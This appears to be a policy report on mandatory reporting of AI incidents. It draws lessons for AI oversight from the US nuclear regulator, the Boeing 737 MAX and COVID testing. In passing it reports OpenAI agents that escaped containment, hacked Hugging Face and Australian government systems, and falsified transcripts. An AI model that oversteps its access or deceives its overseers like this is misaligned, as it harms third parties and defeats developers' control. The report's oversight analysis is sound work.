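On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. Altman had declined to appear (The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026). Kwon agreed that Australia "might not have" discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, and said OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). The company was spending over $500,000 a day searching its records for more incidents.

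Kwon also said that OpenAI now monitored models in real time during training and would notify those affected by an incident before it fully understood what had happened. As evidence, he cited the New South Wales hack, which the company had reported within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. One case is encouraging but doesn't show how often the monitoring misses something. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the inquiry they would welcome mandatory reporting.

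On 10 November the government published the 18 recommendations of a rapid review and accepted them all. It plans a law, due in 2027, that would make developers of frontier models report incidents rapidly and allow independent evaluations. A new regulator would enforce the law with technical help from the AI Safety Institute, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026).

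### What a duty to report needs

A reporting law has to define which events count. If it covers only serious harm, it will miss the Medicare and Gemini cases, and developers will decide for themselves what deserves attention, as Google did. A better threshold for agents would be unauthorised access to someone else's system, whether or not it caused damage.

Near misses need a separate reporting threshold. OpenAI's team noticed the internet access in May, before it led to the attack on Hugging Face, and a report then could have given the company or a government six weeks to intervene. But OpenAI's review covered billions of agent runs, and a safety body with 30 staff could not read a report on every odd one. A law could require near-miss reports only when an agent gets past a control meant to contain it.

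The length of a reporting deadline matters less than the event that starts the clock. In September OpenAI adopted a policy of publishing incidents within six business days of their being "ready for disclosure", which lets the company decide when the clock starts. If it starts when staff first suspect a breach, the first report will contain errors, so the law should let developers correct it later.

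A 72-hour reporting deadline counted from 12 August would have brought the Medicare report forward by 26 days, to 15 August, but 55 days had already passed. Neal Swaelens of Manifold Security therefore told Infosecurity Magazine that mandatory reporting must be combined with monitoring of agents as they run.

The report must also go to someone who can act on it. Services Australia could close its own portal, but it had no reason to know which other agencies needed a warning. A single office with staff on call could alert the owner of the affected system, the signals agency and the AI safety body on the same day.

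Finally, companies need some protection for what they disclose, or the next one in Amazon's position with Fable 5 will say as little as possible. Australia has tried one solution for ordinary cyberattacks. Computer Weekly's *Australia bolsters cyber defences with security bill* explains that a bill introduced in October 2024 restricted how agencies could use information that victims volunteered, although it would not necessarily prevent a criminal investigation.

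Extending that protection to AI developers is harder to justify, because in these cases the developer's own agent did the hacking. The rapid review recommended exploring protections for people who report incidents and near misses. It also asked the government to consider a crime of failing to prevent harm by an AI model, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*. The two are compatible if the protection covers prompt, honest reports and the crime covers gross negligence or concealment. Piper Alderman noted that the November announcement did not mention limits on how the government could use reports.

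### The rules compared

| Place | Status | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | In force since January 2026 | Mainly death, injury or catastrophic harm; also some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority in urgent cases |
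| New York | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Similar to California's | 72 hours | An office in the state's financial services department |
| EU | Enforceable since August 2026 | Serious harm | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Britain | Amendments announced in October 2026 | Serious incidents and near misses, not yet defined | Not announced | Not announced |
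| Australia | Law planned for 2027 | Incidents, not yet defined | "Rapidly" | Australian government |

California's law probably covered the Hugging Face attack, even though nobody was hurt. The law requires developers to report when a model deceives them to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined. But OpenAI announced the attack on 21 July, before the deadlines that would have applied in New York (23 July) and California (4 August).

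A reporting deadline would have made more difference in the Medicare case, but California's law probably does not cover that case, because the break-in injured nobody and there is no public sign that the agent deceived OpenAI. The Gemini cases fall outside the law for the same reasons. New York's law sets a shorter deadline but defines an incident similarly, so it probably does not cover these cases either.

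The EU's code gives developers two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and up to 15 for other serious harm. The five-day rule comes closest to fitting the 2026 intrusions, if it covers developers' internal tests.

Of these plans, only Britain's would explicitly require developers or other organisations to report near misses, though Australia is considering how to encourage such reports. The British government intends to add this requirement to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which already requires a first notice of a serious cyber incident within 24 hours and a full report within 72 hours. That two-stage design would suit AI incidents well. But the bill was written for organisations such as hospitals, energy companies and data centres, which may never notice that an agent has broken in. Unless the amendments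 also cover AI developers, the law will not apply to the companies most likely to have the evidence.

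## Nuclear safety: the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission

American nuclear plants must report many kinds of trouble to the government within hours, even when nobody has been hurt, and government inspectors work at every plant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) enforces these rules and has regulated civilian reactors since 1975. With about 2,500 employees, it is roughly 25 times the size of UK AISI. It has faced two major accidents that its rules had not anticipated and, since 2025, a president determined to change it.

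### How Congress built it to last

Congress created the NRC in 1974 by breaking up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted nuclear power and regulated it. A president cannot abolish the NRC without another Act of Congress, a protection that UK AISI lacks.

Five commissioners run the agency. The president nominates them and the Senate confirms them for five-year terms, and one term ends each June. No more than three may belong to the same party. A new president can choose the chair at once, but if nobody leaves early, it takes about two and a half years to fill three of the five seats. By law, a president may remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

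The companies the NRC regulates pay for most of its work. Reactor owners pay an annual fee, and applicants pay by the hour for staff to review their plans. Congress sets the budget every year, but cutting it saves taxpayers little because the fees repay most of the money. The NRC asked for $892.3 million for fiscal 2027, about 8% less than the year before, according to Nuclear News' *NRC commissioners talk attrition, recruitment, retention at Senate hearing* (2026). The request is almost 90 times CAISI's 2026 budget.

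Each plant typically has two resident inspectors, who are NRC employees with an office on the site. Federal rules give them immediate access to anywhere the plant's workers can go, and forbid the company to warn its staff that an inspector is coming. The NRC moves inspectors to another site after seven years at most, so that they don't become too close to the people they inspect. *Trump has undermined the agency* (Nilsen, 2026) cites an NRC employee who said that inspectors had found significant safety problems that the plants had missed.

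### Three Mile Island

At 4 am on 28 March 1979, pumps supplying water to a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania failed. The reactor shut itself down, and a relief valve opened to release pressure but then stuck open. An indicator in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, so the operators didn't realise that cooling water was escaping. A misleading reading on another gauge led them to think the reactor had too much water, and they cut back its emergency supply. About half the core melted. The first NRC team came from an office near Philadelphia and arrived six hours after the accident began.

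Much the same thing had happened 18 months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The same type of valve stuck open and the operators made the same mistake, but the reactor was running at low power and they found the fault in about 20 minutes. In January 1978 an NRC official warned that operators could misread such an event, but the agency did not pass the warning on to other plants. Six days before the accident at Three Mile Island, NRC inspector James Creswell met two commissioners to raise his concerns about Davis-Besse.

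President Carter appointed an outside commission under John Kemeny, a mathematician who ran Dartmouth College. Its October 1979 report, *The Need for Change*, concluded that the NRC could not ensure acceptable safety without changing its organisation, staff and attitudes. The agency had concentrated on equipment and on a few large accidents, such as a break in a main pipe, and had paid much less attention to combinations of small faults and to the people in the control room. It also had no systematic way of learning from incidents.

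The NRC also commissioned its own inquiry from a Washington lawyer, Mitchell Rogovin, who reported in January 1980. He reached a similar verdict and thought the main weaknesses were in management rather than hardware.

Both inquiries recommended that a single administrator replace the five commissioners, who had struggled to agree on evacuation advice during the accident. President Carter kept the commission, but a reorganisation in 1980 put its chair in charge of emergencies. This was a sensible compromise, because a group with staggered terms is hard for a president to take control of but badly suited to making urgent decisions.

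The agency also changed how it learned about problems. It extended its resident inspector programme, which had begun at some sites in 1978, to every plant. In 1979 it set up an office to look for patterns in reports from all plants. Such an office might have noticed the link between Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island. The industry founded its own institute to share operating experience. The NRC's office lasted until 1999, when a reorganisation split its work among other offices.

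The NRC has not used its powers reliably. In late 2001 its staff suspected cracks at the Davis-Besse plant and drafted an order to shut it down for inspection, but they let the owner keep it running until February. In March 2002 workers found that acid from the cooling water had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold the pressure. The NRC's resident inspectors had missed it. The agency's inspector general later concluded that concern about the owner's finances had influenced the delay.

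### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Nilsen reports that Japanese courts later blamed collusion between the government and the plant's owner, which had largely policed itself. The NRC had to find out whether American plants could survive a similar loss of power, possibly at several reactors at once.

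| Date | What the NRC did or required | Time since the earthquake |
|---|---|---|
| 23 March 2011 | Commissioners ordered a 90-day review, and inspectors began checking emergency equipment at every plant | 12 days |
| 29 April 2011 | Inspectors finished those checks | 7 weeks |
| 12 July 2011 | A task force of senior staff delivered 12 main recommendations | 4 months |
| 12 March 2012 | The NRC issued three orders to plant owners | 1 year |
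| End of 2016 | Main deadline for portable emergency equipment and new gauges for fuel pools | Nearly 6 years |
| June 2019 | Last deadline for stronger vents on older reactors like those at Fukushima | Just over 8 years |
| August 2019 | The NRC published a permanent rule | Over 8 years |

The inspectors could check every plant within weeks because most of them already worked at the plants. The task force finished 111 days after the commissioners ordered its review, which was somewhat longer than planned but still quick for a review of the whole American system.

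After that, engineering and negotiation slowed the work. Owners had to design and buy equipment, and they did much of the installation while reactors were shut for refuelling, which happens only every 18 to 24 months. The delay also gave the commission time to change its position. By January 2019, most of the commissioners who had ordered the review had left, and the commission voted 3 to 2 to drop a staff proposal that would have required owners to protect the new equipment against updated estimates of floods and earthquakes.

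The NRC can act faster when it believes a plant is unsafe. In March 1987 it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after hearing that operators had been sleeping in the control room. After Fukushima, it judged that American plants could keep running while their owners made improvements.

### A president who wanted a different regulator

On 23 May 2025 Donald Trump signed the executive order *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. It told the NRC to decide within 18 months on any application to build and operate a reactor, and within a year on any application to keep one running. Limits on the hourly fees the NRC can collect would enforce these deadlines. The order also called for staff cuts and gave the agency 18 months to rewrite its rules. Since then, the White House budget office has been able to review reactor safety rules, which the NRC used to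 settle on its own.

Three weeks later, on 13 June, Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner and former chair whose term ran until 2029, in an email that gave no reason. NPR's *President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) quotes a White House spokeswoman who said organisations work better when leaders are "rowing in the same direction". Hanson said the dismissal was contrary to law. No president had fired an NRC commissioner before, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission*.

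The agency also lost experienced staff. Its headcount fell from 2,957 in July 2024 to 2,477 in June 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's *The NRC Lost A Sixth Of Its Staff* (2026), an opinion article citing figures from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The article objects to calling this a purge, since the NRC dismissed only four people and nine in ten of those who left had retired or resigned. That is fair about dismissals, but people also retire early because they dislike what is happening to their workplace. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the NRC had lost its most experienced people and would replace them with "interns and fellows" (FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*).

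The commission is also cutting inspections. An internal plan that Nilsen saw would cut annual inspection hours by 40% but leave the resident inspectors in place. In May, a senator praised the commission for revising its inspection programmes earlier in the year (Senate Environment and Public Works Committee, *Hearing to Examine NRC's Proposed FY 2027 Budget*, 2026), so the commissioners seem to have adopted some version of the plan. Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, defended the cuts by saying that inspections of mature programmes rarely find much.

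This is a reasonable argument for checking familiar equipment less often. But the largest cut, 56%, would be to inspections of emergency preparedness, which matters whatever the cause of an accident. A low number of findings in those inspections is weak evidence of how a plant would cope with an accident nobody had foreseen.

In November the NRC also narrowed the work of its independent committee of reactor safety experts. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that the committee will focus on "novel or noteworthy" issues, which could help it catch surprises. But it will have less power to act on them, because it will lose its right to propose a new rule and receive an answer within 90 days. The change takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections by 17 December.

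### What remains after Trump v. Slaughter

Hanson's dismissal broke the law as courts had interpreted it since 1935, when the Supreme Court upheld limits on a president's power to remove members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. The court overruled that decision by 6 to 3 on 29 June 2026 in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about FTC commissioner Rebecca Slaughter, whom Trump had dismissed without giving a reason the statute allowed. The majority held that officials who exercise the president's executive power must be removable at will.

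The ruling decided only the FTC's case. But the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the court counts issuing binding rules, judging cases within the agency and suing companies as executive power. The NRC issues binding rules, decides disputes over licences and fines plant owners, so the court's reasoning very likely covers its commissioners too. Clark, Cheuk and Farah's *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies* (2026) reports that Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent named the NRC among the agencies that would probably lose their independence.

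Ten days after the ruling, the White House cited it when dismissing two members of the Election Assistance Commission, which certifies voting systems. A third member resigned, which left the commission with no members (Erickson and Banco, 2026, *Trump fires Election Assistance Commission members ahead of midterms*).

| Feature | What it still protects |
|---|---|
| Founding statute | The agency's existence and its legal duties |
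| Fixed terms | Very little if the president wants a commissioner gone |
| Limit of three seats per party | One party cannot hold four seats, but the president can leave the others empty |
| Senate confirmation | The Senate can reject a replacement |
| Fees | Most of the budget costs taxpayers nothing, though Congress still sets it |
| Resident inspectors | Their access to plants, which comes from federal rules |

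The commission needs only three members present to do business, which weakens the party limit. A president could dismiss everyone from the other party, leave their seats empty and still have a working commission. All five seats were filled in May 2026, so this has not happened at the NRC.

Congress could raise that minimum or require more than a simple majority for important decisions. The Congressional Research Service discusses both options for commissions in general. Either change would give the minority party some influence again, but it would also make it easier for a few absent members to stop the agency from acting. That would be dangerous during an accident unless the chair kept the emergency powers that date from 1980.

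The NRC therefore still has considerable protection, but most of it covers the institution rather than the people who lead it. No statute protects either CAISI or its director.

### Whether protection makes a regulator slow

The White House accused the NRC of trying to protect Americans from "the most remote risks" while ignoring the downsides of having less nuclear power. According to its order, companies completed 133 of the reactors that the United States authorised between 1954 and 1978, but only two of those authorised since then had entered commercial operation. The White House also blamed hourly fees, since an agency that charges by the hour has no financial reason to finish quickly. The NRC's rules hindered new technology because they were written for large water-cooled reactors, and companies with other designs had to ask for exemptions.

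These weaknesses are real, but the number of reactors is poor evidence that the NRC caused the decline. Utilities cancelled dozens of orders in the 1970s and 1980s as electricity demand slowed and interest rates rose. The NRC took nearly four years to license two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, and their owners then took more than a decade to finish building them. Freedom Bunker, which is sympathetic to the president's reforms, acknowledges that most of the other applications from that period did not lead to new reactors.

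The NRC has recently become faster. In September 2026 it approved construction of a small reactor, the BWRX-300, after 14 months, four months ahead of schedule. This shows that the agency can work to a deadline, but not that dismissing a commissioner helped. Congress had already passed a law in 2024, with support from both parties, telling the NRC to work more efficiently, and the agency can meet deadlines without the president controlling who votes.

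Some supporters of nuclear power thought Hanson's removal would slow the industry down. The American Nuclear Society (2025), which represents nuclear professionals, warned that arbitrary removals create uncertainty and could delay new reactors. A company that spends billions on a reactor needs the rules to last beyond the next election. They may not last if each new president can replace the commission to speed up or stop licences.

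The objection is stronger when applied to safety measures. The years that passed after Fukushima show that the NRC's procedures also delay the rules its critics think it is too eager to impose. An AI regulator modelled closely on the NRC could be just as late in introducing protections.

### What carries over to AI

On-site inspectors are the most useful part of the NRC's approach. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI failed to connect early signs that different teams had noticed, much as the NRC had failed to pass on the warning from Davis-Besse. An inspector with an office at OpenAI and the right to read incident records might have connected those signs, and could have warned other developers. Proposals to place outside evaluators inside AI laboratories are based on the same idea.

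An inspector's right of access matters as much as being based on site. METR's investigators saw only what OpenAI agreed to show them, whereas a resident inspector can look at something because it seems odd, before anyone knows whether it is a risk. Inspectors can still miss a serious problem, as they did with the hole at Davis-Besse, so they would supplement incident reports and testing, not replace them.

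AI safety bodies could also adopt fee funding fairly easily. Five developers have testing agreements with CAISI. If they split the equivalent of UK AISI's annual budget, about £66 million, each would pay around £13 million, a small amount for companies of their size. A fixed annual charge would avoid the incentive to prolong reviews, but a body with only five payers would need to ensure that none could refuse to pay after an unwelcome finding. Fees would not prevent political control, since Trump's order uses limits on fees to control the NRC.

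The NRC's approach to licensing is much harder to copy. The average American plant is about 42 years old, so a lesson learned at one reactor can remain useful at others for decades. An 18-month review is also short compared with a reactor's life. A review of that length that began when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview would end in October 2027, but the company had released two successors to the model by September 2026.

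A reactor also stays in one place and cannot run without a licence, while an AI developer can run many copies of a model in several countries. If the developer publishes the model's files, it cannot get them back. An AI inspector would therefore do better to examine company practices that change less often than the models, such as how a company isolates its tests, monitors its agents and passes on warnings.

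## Aviation safety: the Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018 and March 2019, two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing all 346 people on board. In both cases a faulty sensor led flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing did not tell pilots that the software existed until after the first crash.

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes safety rules, certifies new aircraft and can ground them. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent accident investigator, can only recommend changes. The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017 after leaving much of the checking to Boeing employees.

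### How Boeing's employees worked for the FAA

Federal law lets the FAA delegate certification work to qualified people outside government. At Boeing, a unit of employees checked designs against the FAA's rules on the agency's behalf. Before 2009, the FAA appointed the engineers who did this work and they answered directly to the agency, but after that Boeing chose and managed them.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) reports that Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that oversaw it had 45, including 24 engineers. The office had two technical staff for each of Boeing's five aircraft programmes. The reviewers came from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities.

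Most aviation authorities use delegation because it gives them a pool of expertise, and the reviewers thought it could be safe with enough oversight. But the FAA initially let Boeing's unit approve about 40% of the plans for certifying the 737 MAX, and later handed over more. Boeing's procedures also discouraged the unit's engineers from contacting the FAA before trying to settle a question inside the company.

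Some of these engineers felt pressure from their employer. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) cites a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of respondents reported "undue pressure". Democratic staff wrote the report, and its language is harsh, but they drew heavily on Boeing and FAA records, and the international reviewers also found signs of undue pressure.

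Boeing also had a commercial reason to play down anything new in the aircraft. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per plane if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous model. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the discount could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million.

### What MCAS did and how it escaped full review

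Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them further forward. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), these changes led Boeing to add the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which was meant to make the aircraft handle like its predecessors. When the nose pitched too far above the oncoming air, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

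The aircraft had two sensors that measured this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor wrongly reported a steep angle, MCAS pushed the nose down in normal flight. When the pilots corrected it, MCAS could activate again seconds later. On the Lion Air flight that crashed in October 2018, this happened more than 20 times.

Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual high-speed manoeuvres. In March 2016 its managers approved a version that also worked at low speeds, where the stabiliser has to move further to have the same effect. The limit on each movement rose from 0.6 degrees to 2.5 degrees. The FAA never fully reviewed the stronger version, for several reasons:

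- In June 2013 Boeing staff had decided to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". One of the employees who represented the FAA agreed.
- The FAA at first kept the safety documents on MCAS for its own review, but later delegated them to Boeing.
- Boeing did not repeat its analysis of possible failures after the redesign, and it did not update some of the certification documents. It also spread its description of MCAS over several documents, so a reader of any one of them would have missed important details.
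- Hours after the managers approved the redesign, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The House committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps.

People at Boeing had noticed the weaknesses. In 2015 an employee representing the FAA asked whether the failure of a single sensor could trigger MCAS. In 2016 someone in the same unit raised a concern about whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly. Colleagues dismissed this concern, and the FAA did not hear of it. After the crashes, the FAA's summary of its review of the redesigned aircraft (FAA, 2021) listed the single sensor and the repeated commands as the first two safety issues.

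Boeing also knew that its assumptions about pilots were optimistic. FAA guidance assumes that a pilot will respond to a runaway stabiliser within four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS failure and called the result "catastrophic". At least four of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test. The committee found no evidence that they or anyone else at Boeing told the agency.

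In February 2021, the Transportation Department's inspector general reported that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

### From the first crash to the grounding

| Date | What happened | Days since the first crash |
|---|---|---|
| 29 October 2018 | Lion Air flight 610 crashes in Indonesia, killing 189 people | 0 |
| 7 November 2018 | The FAA orders airlines to add instructions for a runaway stabiliser to their manuals | 9 |
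| 3 December 2018 | FAA staff estimate how many more crashes to expect without a fix | 35 |
| 11 December 2018 | An FAA review board considers the estimate, and the aircraft keeps flying | 43 |
| 10 March 2019 | Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashes, killing 157 people | 132 |
| 11 March 2019 | China grounds the aircraft; the FAA says it may keep flying | 133 |
| 12 March 2019 | European authorities ground it; the FAA says it has "no basis" to do so | 134 |
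| 13 March 2019 | Canada grounds it, followed by the FAA | 135 |

The November order did not mention MCAS, though the FAA already knew that the system had reacted to a faulty sensor and that Boeing would have to change the design. The FAA still had to decide whether the aircraft could fly in the meantime.

In December, FAA staff estimated that even with the new instructions in the manuals, there would be more than 15 further fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths if Boeing never fixed MCAS. They assumed a fleet of 4,800 aircraft, each flying for 30 years.

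However, the FAA expected a fix by July 2019, according to a timeline by the inspector general that the House committee cites. The same figures imply a much smaller risk over those few months. A fleet of 4,800 aircraft flying for 30 years accumulates 144,000 aircraft-years, so 15 crashes would be one per 9,600 aircraft-years. The 387 aircraft in service by March 2019 would fly about 258 aircraft-years in eight months, so the chance of a crash before the fix would be about 3%.

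This low figure depended on the assumption that only one pilot in 100 would respond wrongly. If one in ten did, the chance of a crash before July would rise to nearly one in four. Two crews had already faced the fault. The first recovered after an off-duty pilot in the cockpit told them what to do, and the second crashed in the same aircraft the next day. Two flights are too few to establish a failure rate, but they suggest it was higher than 1%.

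Ali Bahrami, the FAA's top safety official, told the committee's staff that he did not know the details of the estimate, and the FAA refused to say which senior leaders had seen it. In February 2019, Bahrami and his colleagues described the Lion Air crash to two members of Congress as a "one-off".

### Other countries as a backstop

After the Ethiopian crash, the FAA wanted evidence that the aircraft was unsafe before grounding it. For China and the European authorities, two similar crashes within five months were enough reason to stop flights while they learned more. The FAA grounded the aircraft only after new data pointed to similarities between the two flights.

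The foreign groundings mattered because American airlines operated only 74 of the 387 aircraft. Once Europe, China and others had grounded the plane, much of the fleet could not fly, whatever the FAA decided.

Foreign regulators had been much less useful before the crashes because, under agreements between governments, they relied largely on the FAA's certification and so accepted its mistakes. AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* called the 2019 review a blow to the FAA's long-established primacy among aviation authorities. European regulators then did more of their own checking. They let the 737 MAX return in January 2021, ten weeks after the FAA, and Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights until January 2023.

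A second regulator is a useful check if it has its own experts and the legal power to block a product. In AI, the EU has that power, but Britain has the more experienced testers.

### What the NTSB's independence added

Indonesia and Ethiopia led the investigations because the crashes happened there. The NTSB took part because the aircraft was American-made. It made recommendations before either country had published its final report.

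In September 2019 the NTSB published seven recommendations to the FAA, which Insurance Journal (2019) summarised as a call for better flight testing of automated flight-control systems. The NTSB had found that Boeing's simulator tests reproduced the unwanted stabiliser movement but not the alarms that a failed sensor would set off. The Lion Air and Ethiopian pilots had faced several conflicting warnings at once while the nose kept dropping. The NTSB wanted the FAA to make Boeing redo its assessments with all those alarms included.

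The FAA had looked more narrowly at whether Boeing followed the rules. In February 2019, a draft review by the agency's Boeing office found that the company had broken none of them on MCAS. That may have been right, but the rules relied on doubtful assumptions about pilots. The international reviewers traced one assumption, a three-second reaction time, to guidance from the 1960s, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. An agency that writes the rules may find it harder than an outsider to see that a compliant aircraft can still be dangerous.

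The international review also shows that a regulator can invite useful criticism. The FAA commissioned it and chose a former NTSB chairman, Christopher Hart, to lead it. But the FAA also set the review's scope, which excluded whether the aircraft was ready to return to service. The NTSB, by contrast, can investigate an accident and publish its findings without the FAA's permission.

The NTSB still needs help from companies, because no outside investigator knows an aircraft as well as the people who built it. Under its party system, it invites manufacturers, airlines and unions to send technical experts to an investigation, and the FAA always takes part. The experts help gather and check facts under the direction of an NTSB investigator, but NTSB staff write the analysis. Parties may not send lawyers or insurers, and may not release information about the investigation without permission.

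The NTSB enforces these rules. In June 2024, it cut off Boeing's access to information from its investigation of another accident after the company discussed the case with reporters. METR's investigators had no such authority over OpenAI when they examined the Hugging Face attack.

Critics of the party system point out that a manufacturer may face lawsuits over a crash and so has an interest in what investigators conclude, while the victims' families cannot take part in the investigation. The NTSB's control of the analysis reduces this problem, though a company can still influence which facts the investigators see.

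The NTSB cannot make rules, so it depends on its reputation. It publishes its evidence and debates its findings in public meetings, and by its own count recipients have acted on more than 80% of its recommendations, though that figure counts minor and important changes equally. In November 2014, more than two years before the FAA certified the 737 MAX, the NTSB reported on battery fires in another Boeing aircraft, the 787. It found inadequate testing, poor assumptions and weak FAA oversight, and the House committee saw "striking parallels" with the 737 MAX case.

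The NTSB's independence from the president is now also less certain. In May 2025 Donald Trump removed its vice chair, Alvin Brown, before Brown's term ended. The law gives board members the same protection from dismissal as NRC commissioners. The Supreme Court's reasoning in *Trump v. Slaughter* applies less clearly to the NTSB because the board does not make rules. It does, however, hear appeals from pilots whose licences the FAA suspends. The board still had four members after the removal, enough to keep working.

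### The 2020 law and the door plug

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act with support from both parties. It kept delegation but changed how it works:

- The FAA must approve the individual employees who act on its behalf.
- Those employees can speak directly to FAA staff, and managers who interfere with their work face fines.
- Before the FAA delegates work on a critical design feature, it must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave.
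- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about systems that can move the flight controls without a command from the pilot.

These changes would have addressed much of what went wrong with MCAS. But on 5 January 2024, a door plug blew out of the side of a 737 MAX 9 soon after the plane took off from Portland, Oregon. The plug was a panel filling an opening for an emergency exit that the airline did not need. Nobody died, though the accident could easily have been worse.

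The cause was mainly a manufacturing error rather than the aircraft's design. Boeing's workers had removed the door plug at the factory to repair nearby rivets and put it back without the four bolts that hold it in place. They made no record of removing it, so nobody knew it needed checking. The NTSB concluded in June 2025 that Boeing had failed to train and supervise its workers adequately. It also blamed the FAA for missing repeated problems in Boeing's factories.

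Congress had responded to a failure of certification, and most of the new law concerned how the FAA approves designs. The law also required manufacturers to adopt safety management systems, but the next accident resulted from a failure in production, which had received less attention. Mike Whitaker, then head of the FAA, admitted in June 2024 that the agency had been "too hands-off" and had relied too much on checking paperwork. He put more inspectors in the factories.

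The new rules on delegation had not fully protected the Boeing employees who represented the FAA. An expert panel that the law had created reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation had made it harder for managers to punish them, but that managers could still do so through decisions about pay and layoffs.

The FAA did act much faster in an emergency. It grounded the affected aircraft the day after the blowout, before anyone had established the cause. This was a somewhat easier case than a software fault, because a hole in the side of an aircraft is harder to dispute and inspectors could look for loose or missing bolts within hours. The aircraft began to return to service three weeks later.

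### Whether a regulator could do the work itself

In March 2019 Dan Elwell, then acting head of the FAA, told senators that doing all certification work inside the agency would take roughly 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. That is a large increase for an agency with about 45,000 staff, but it looks smaller next to the cost of the crashes. By January 2020 Boeing expected the grounding to cost it more than $18 billion.

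The FAA would find it harder to recruit experts than to get the money to hire them. The engineers who understand a new aircraft best are usually the ones designing it. If the FAA hired them, they would gradually lose touch with the latest work, and Boeing could offer many of them more to stay. PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019) reported that the FAA had lacked the expertise to understand MCAS, and the international reviewers noted that the agency had very few specialists in how people interact with machines.

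The argument that a regulator cannot replace a company's experts is convincing, but the FAA did not need 10,000 more people to catch the problem with MCAS. The reviewers believed that Boeing would probably have made the system safer if the FAA had taken part in certifying it. Taking part would have required a few specialists with time to study whatever was new in the aircraft, and a rule that the FAA could not delegate the certification of those parts before it understood them.

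It would also have helped if the Boeing employees representing the FAA had felt free to call the agency. Some of them knew about the slow response in the simulator, and their unit had raised concerns about the single sensor and the repeated activations. The FAA's mistake was to depend on these experts while letting Boeing control their careers and much of their contact with the agency.

AI safety bodies are in a weaker position than the FAA was. They are too small to search every developer's records, so they will have to rely on the developers' staff for most of what they know about internal tests. Those employees would be more useful if they could report anything new or strange directly to the safety bodies, without first persuading a manager whose product launch might suffer.

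## Public health: coronavirus testing in the United States and South Korea in 2020

South Korea and the United States both confirmed their first case of COVID-19 on 20 January 2020, and both authorised their first test on 4 February. Three days later, 47 South Korean medical institutions began testing patients. On 21 February, only seven American public health laboratories were using the test from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national disease agency.

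The United States had more scientists and money, but South Korea had changed its procedures because it had handled a similar outbreak badly five years earlier.

### South Korea's failure in 2015

Another coronavirus causes Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a severe lung disease. In May 2015 one infected traveller brought MERS to South Korea, where it spread through hospitals. Lee (2020), in *Steering the Private Sector in COVID-19 Diagnostic Test Kit Development*, counts 186 cases and 36 deaths, though other counts of deaths are slightly higher. About 17,000 people went into quarantine, and critics attacked the government for reacting slowly.

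The Korea Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (KCDC) did all the MERS testing itself until 30 May, when 17 regional public laboratories joined. Commercial laboratories and hospitals followed in the first week of June. By then new cases were falling, but daily tests were still rising because the laboratories had not kept up with demand, according to *Optimal Timing for Expanding Diagnostic Laboratories, South Korea* (Park, Kim and Lee, 2025). No company had an approved MERS test, so hospitals had to use products meant for research, and officials needed time to work out which were reliable.

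The government then made several changes:

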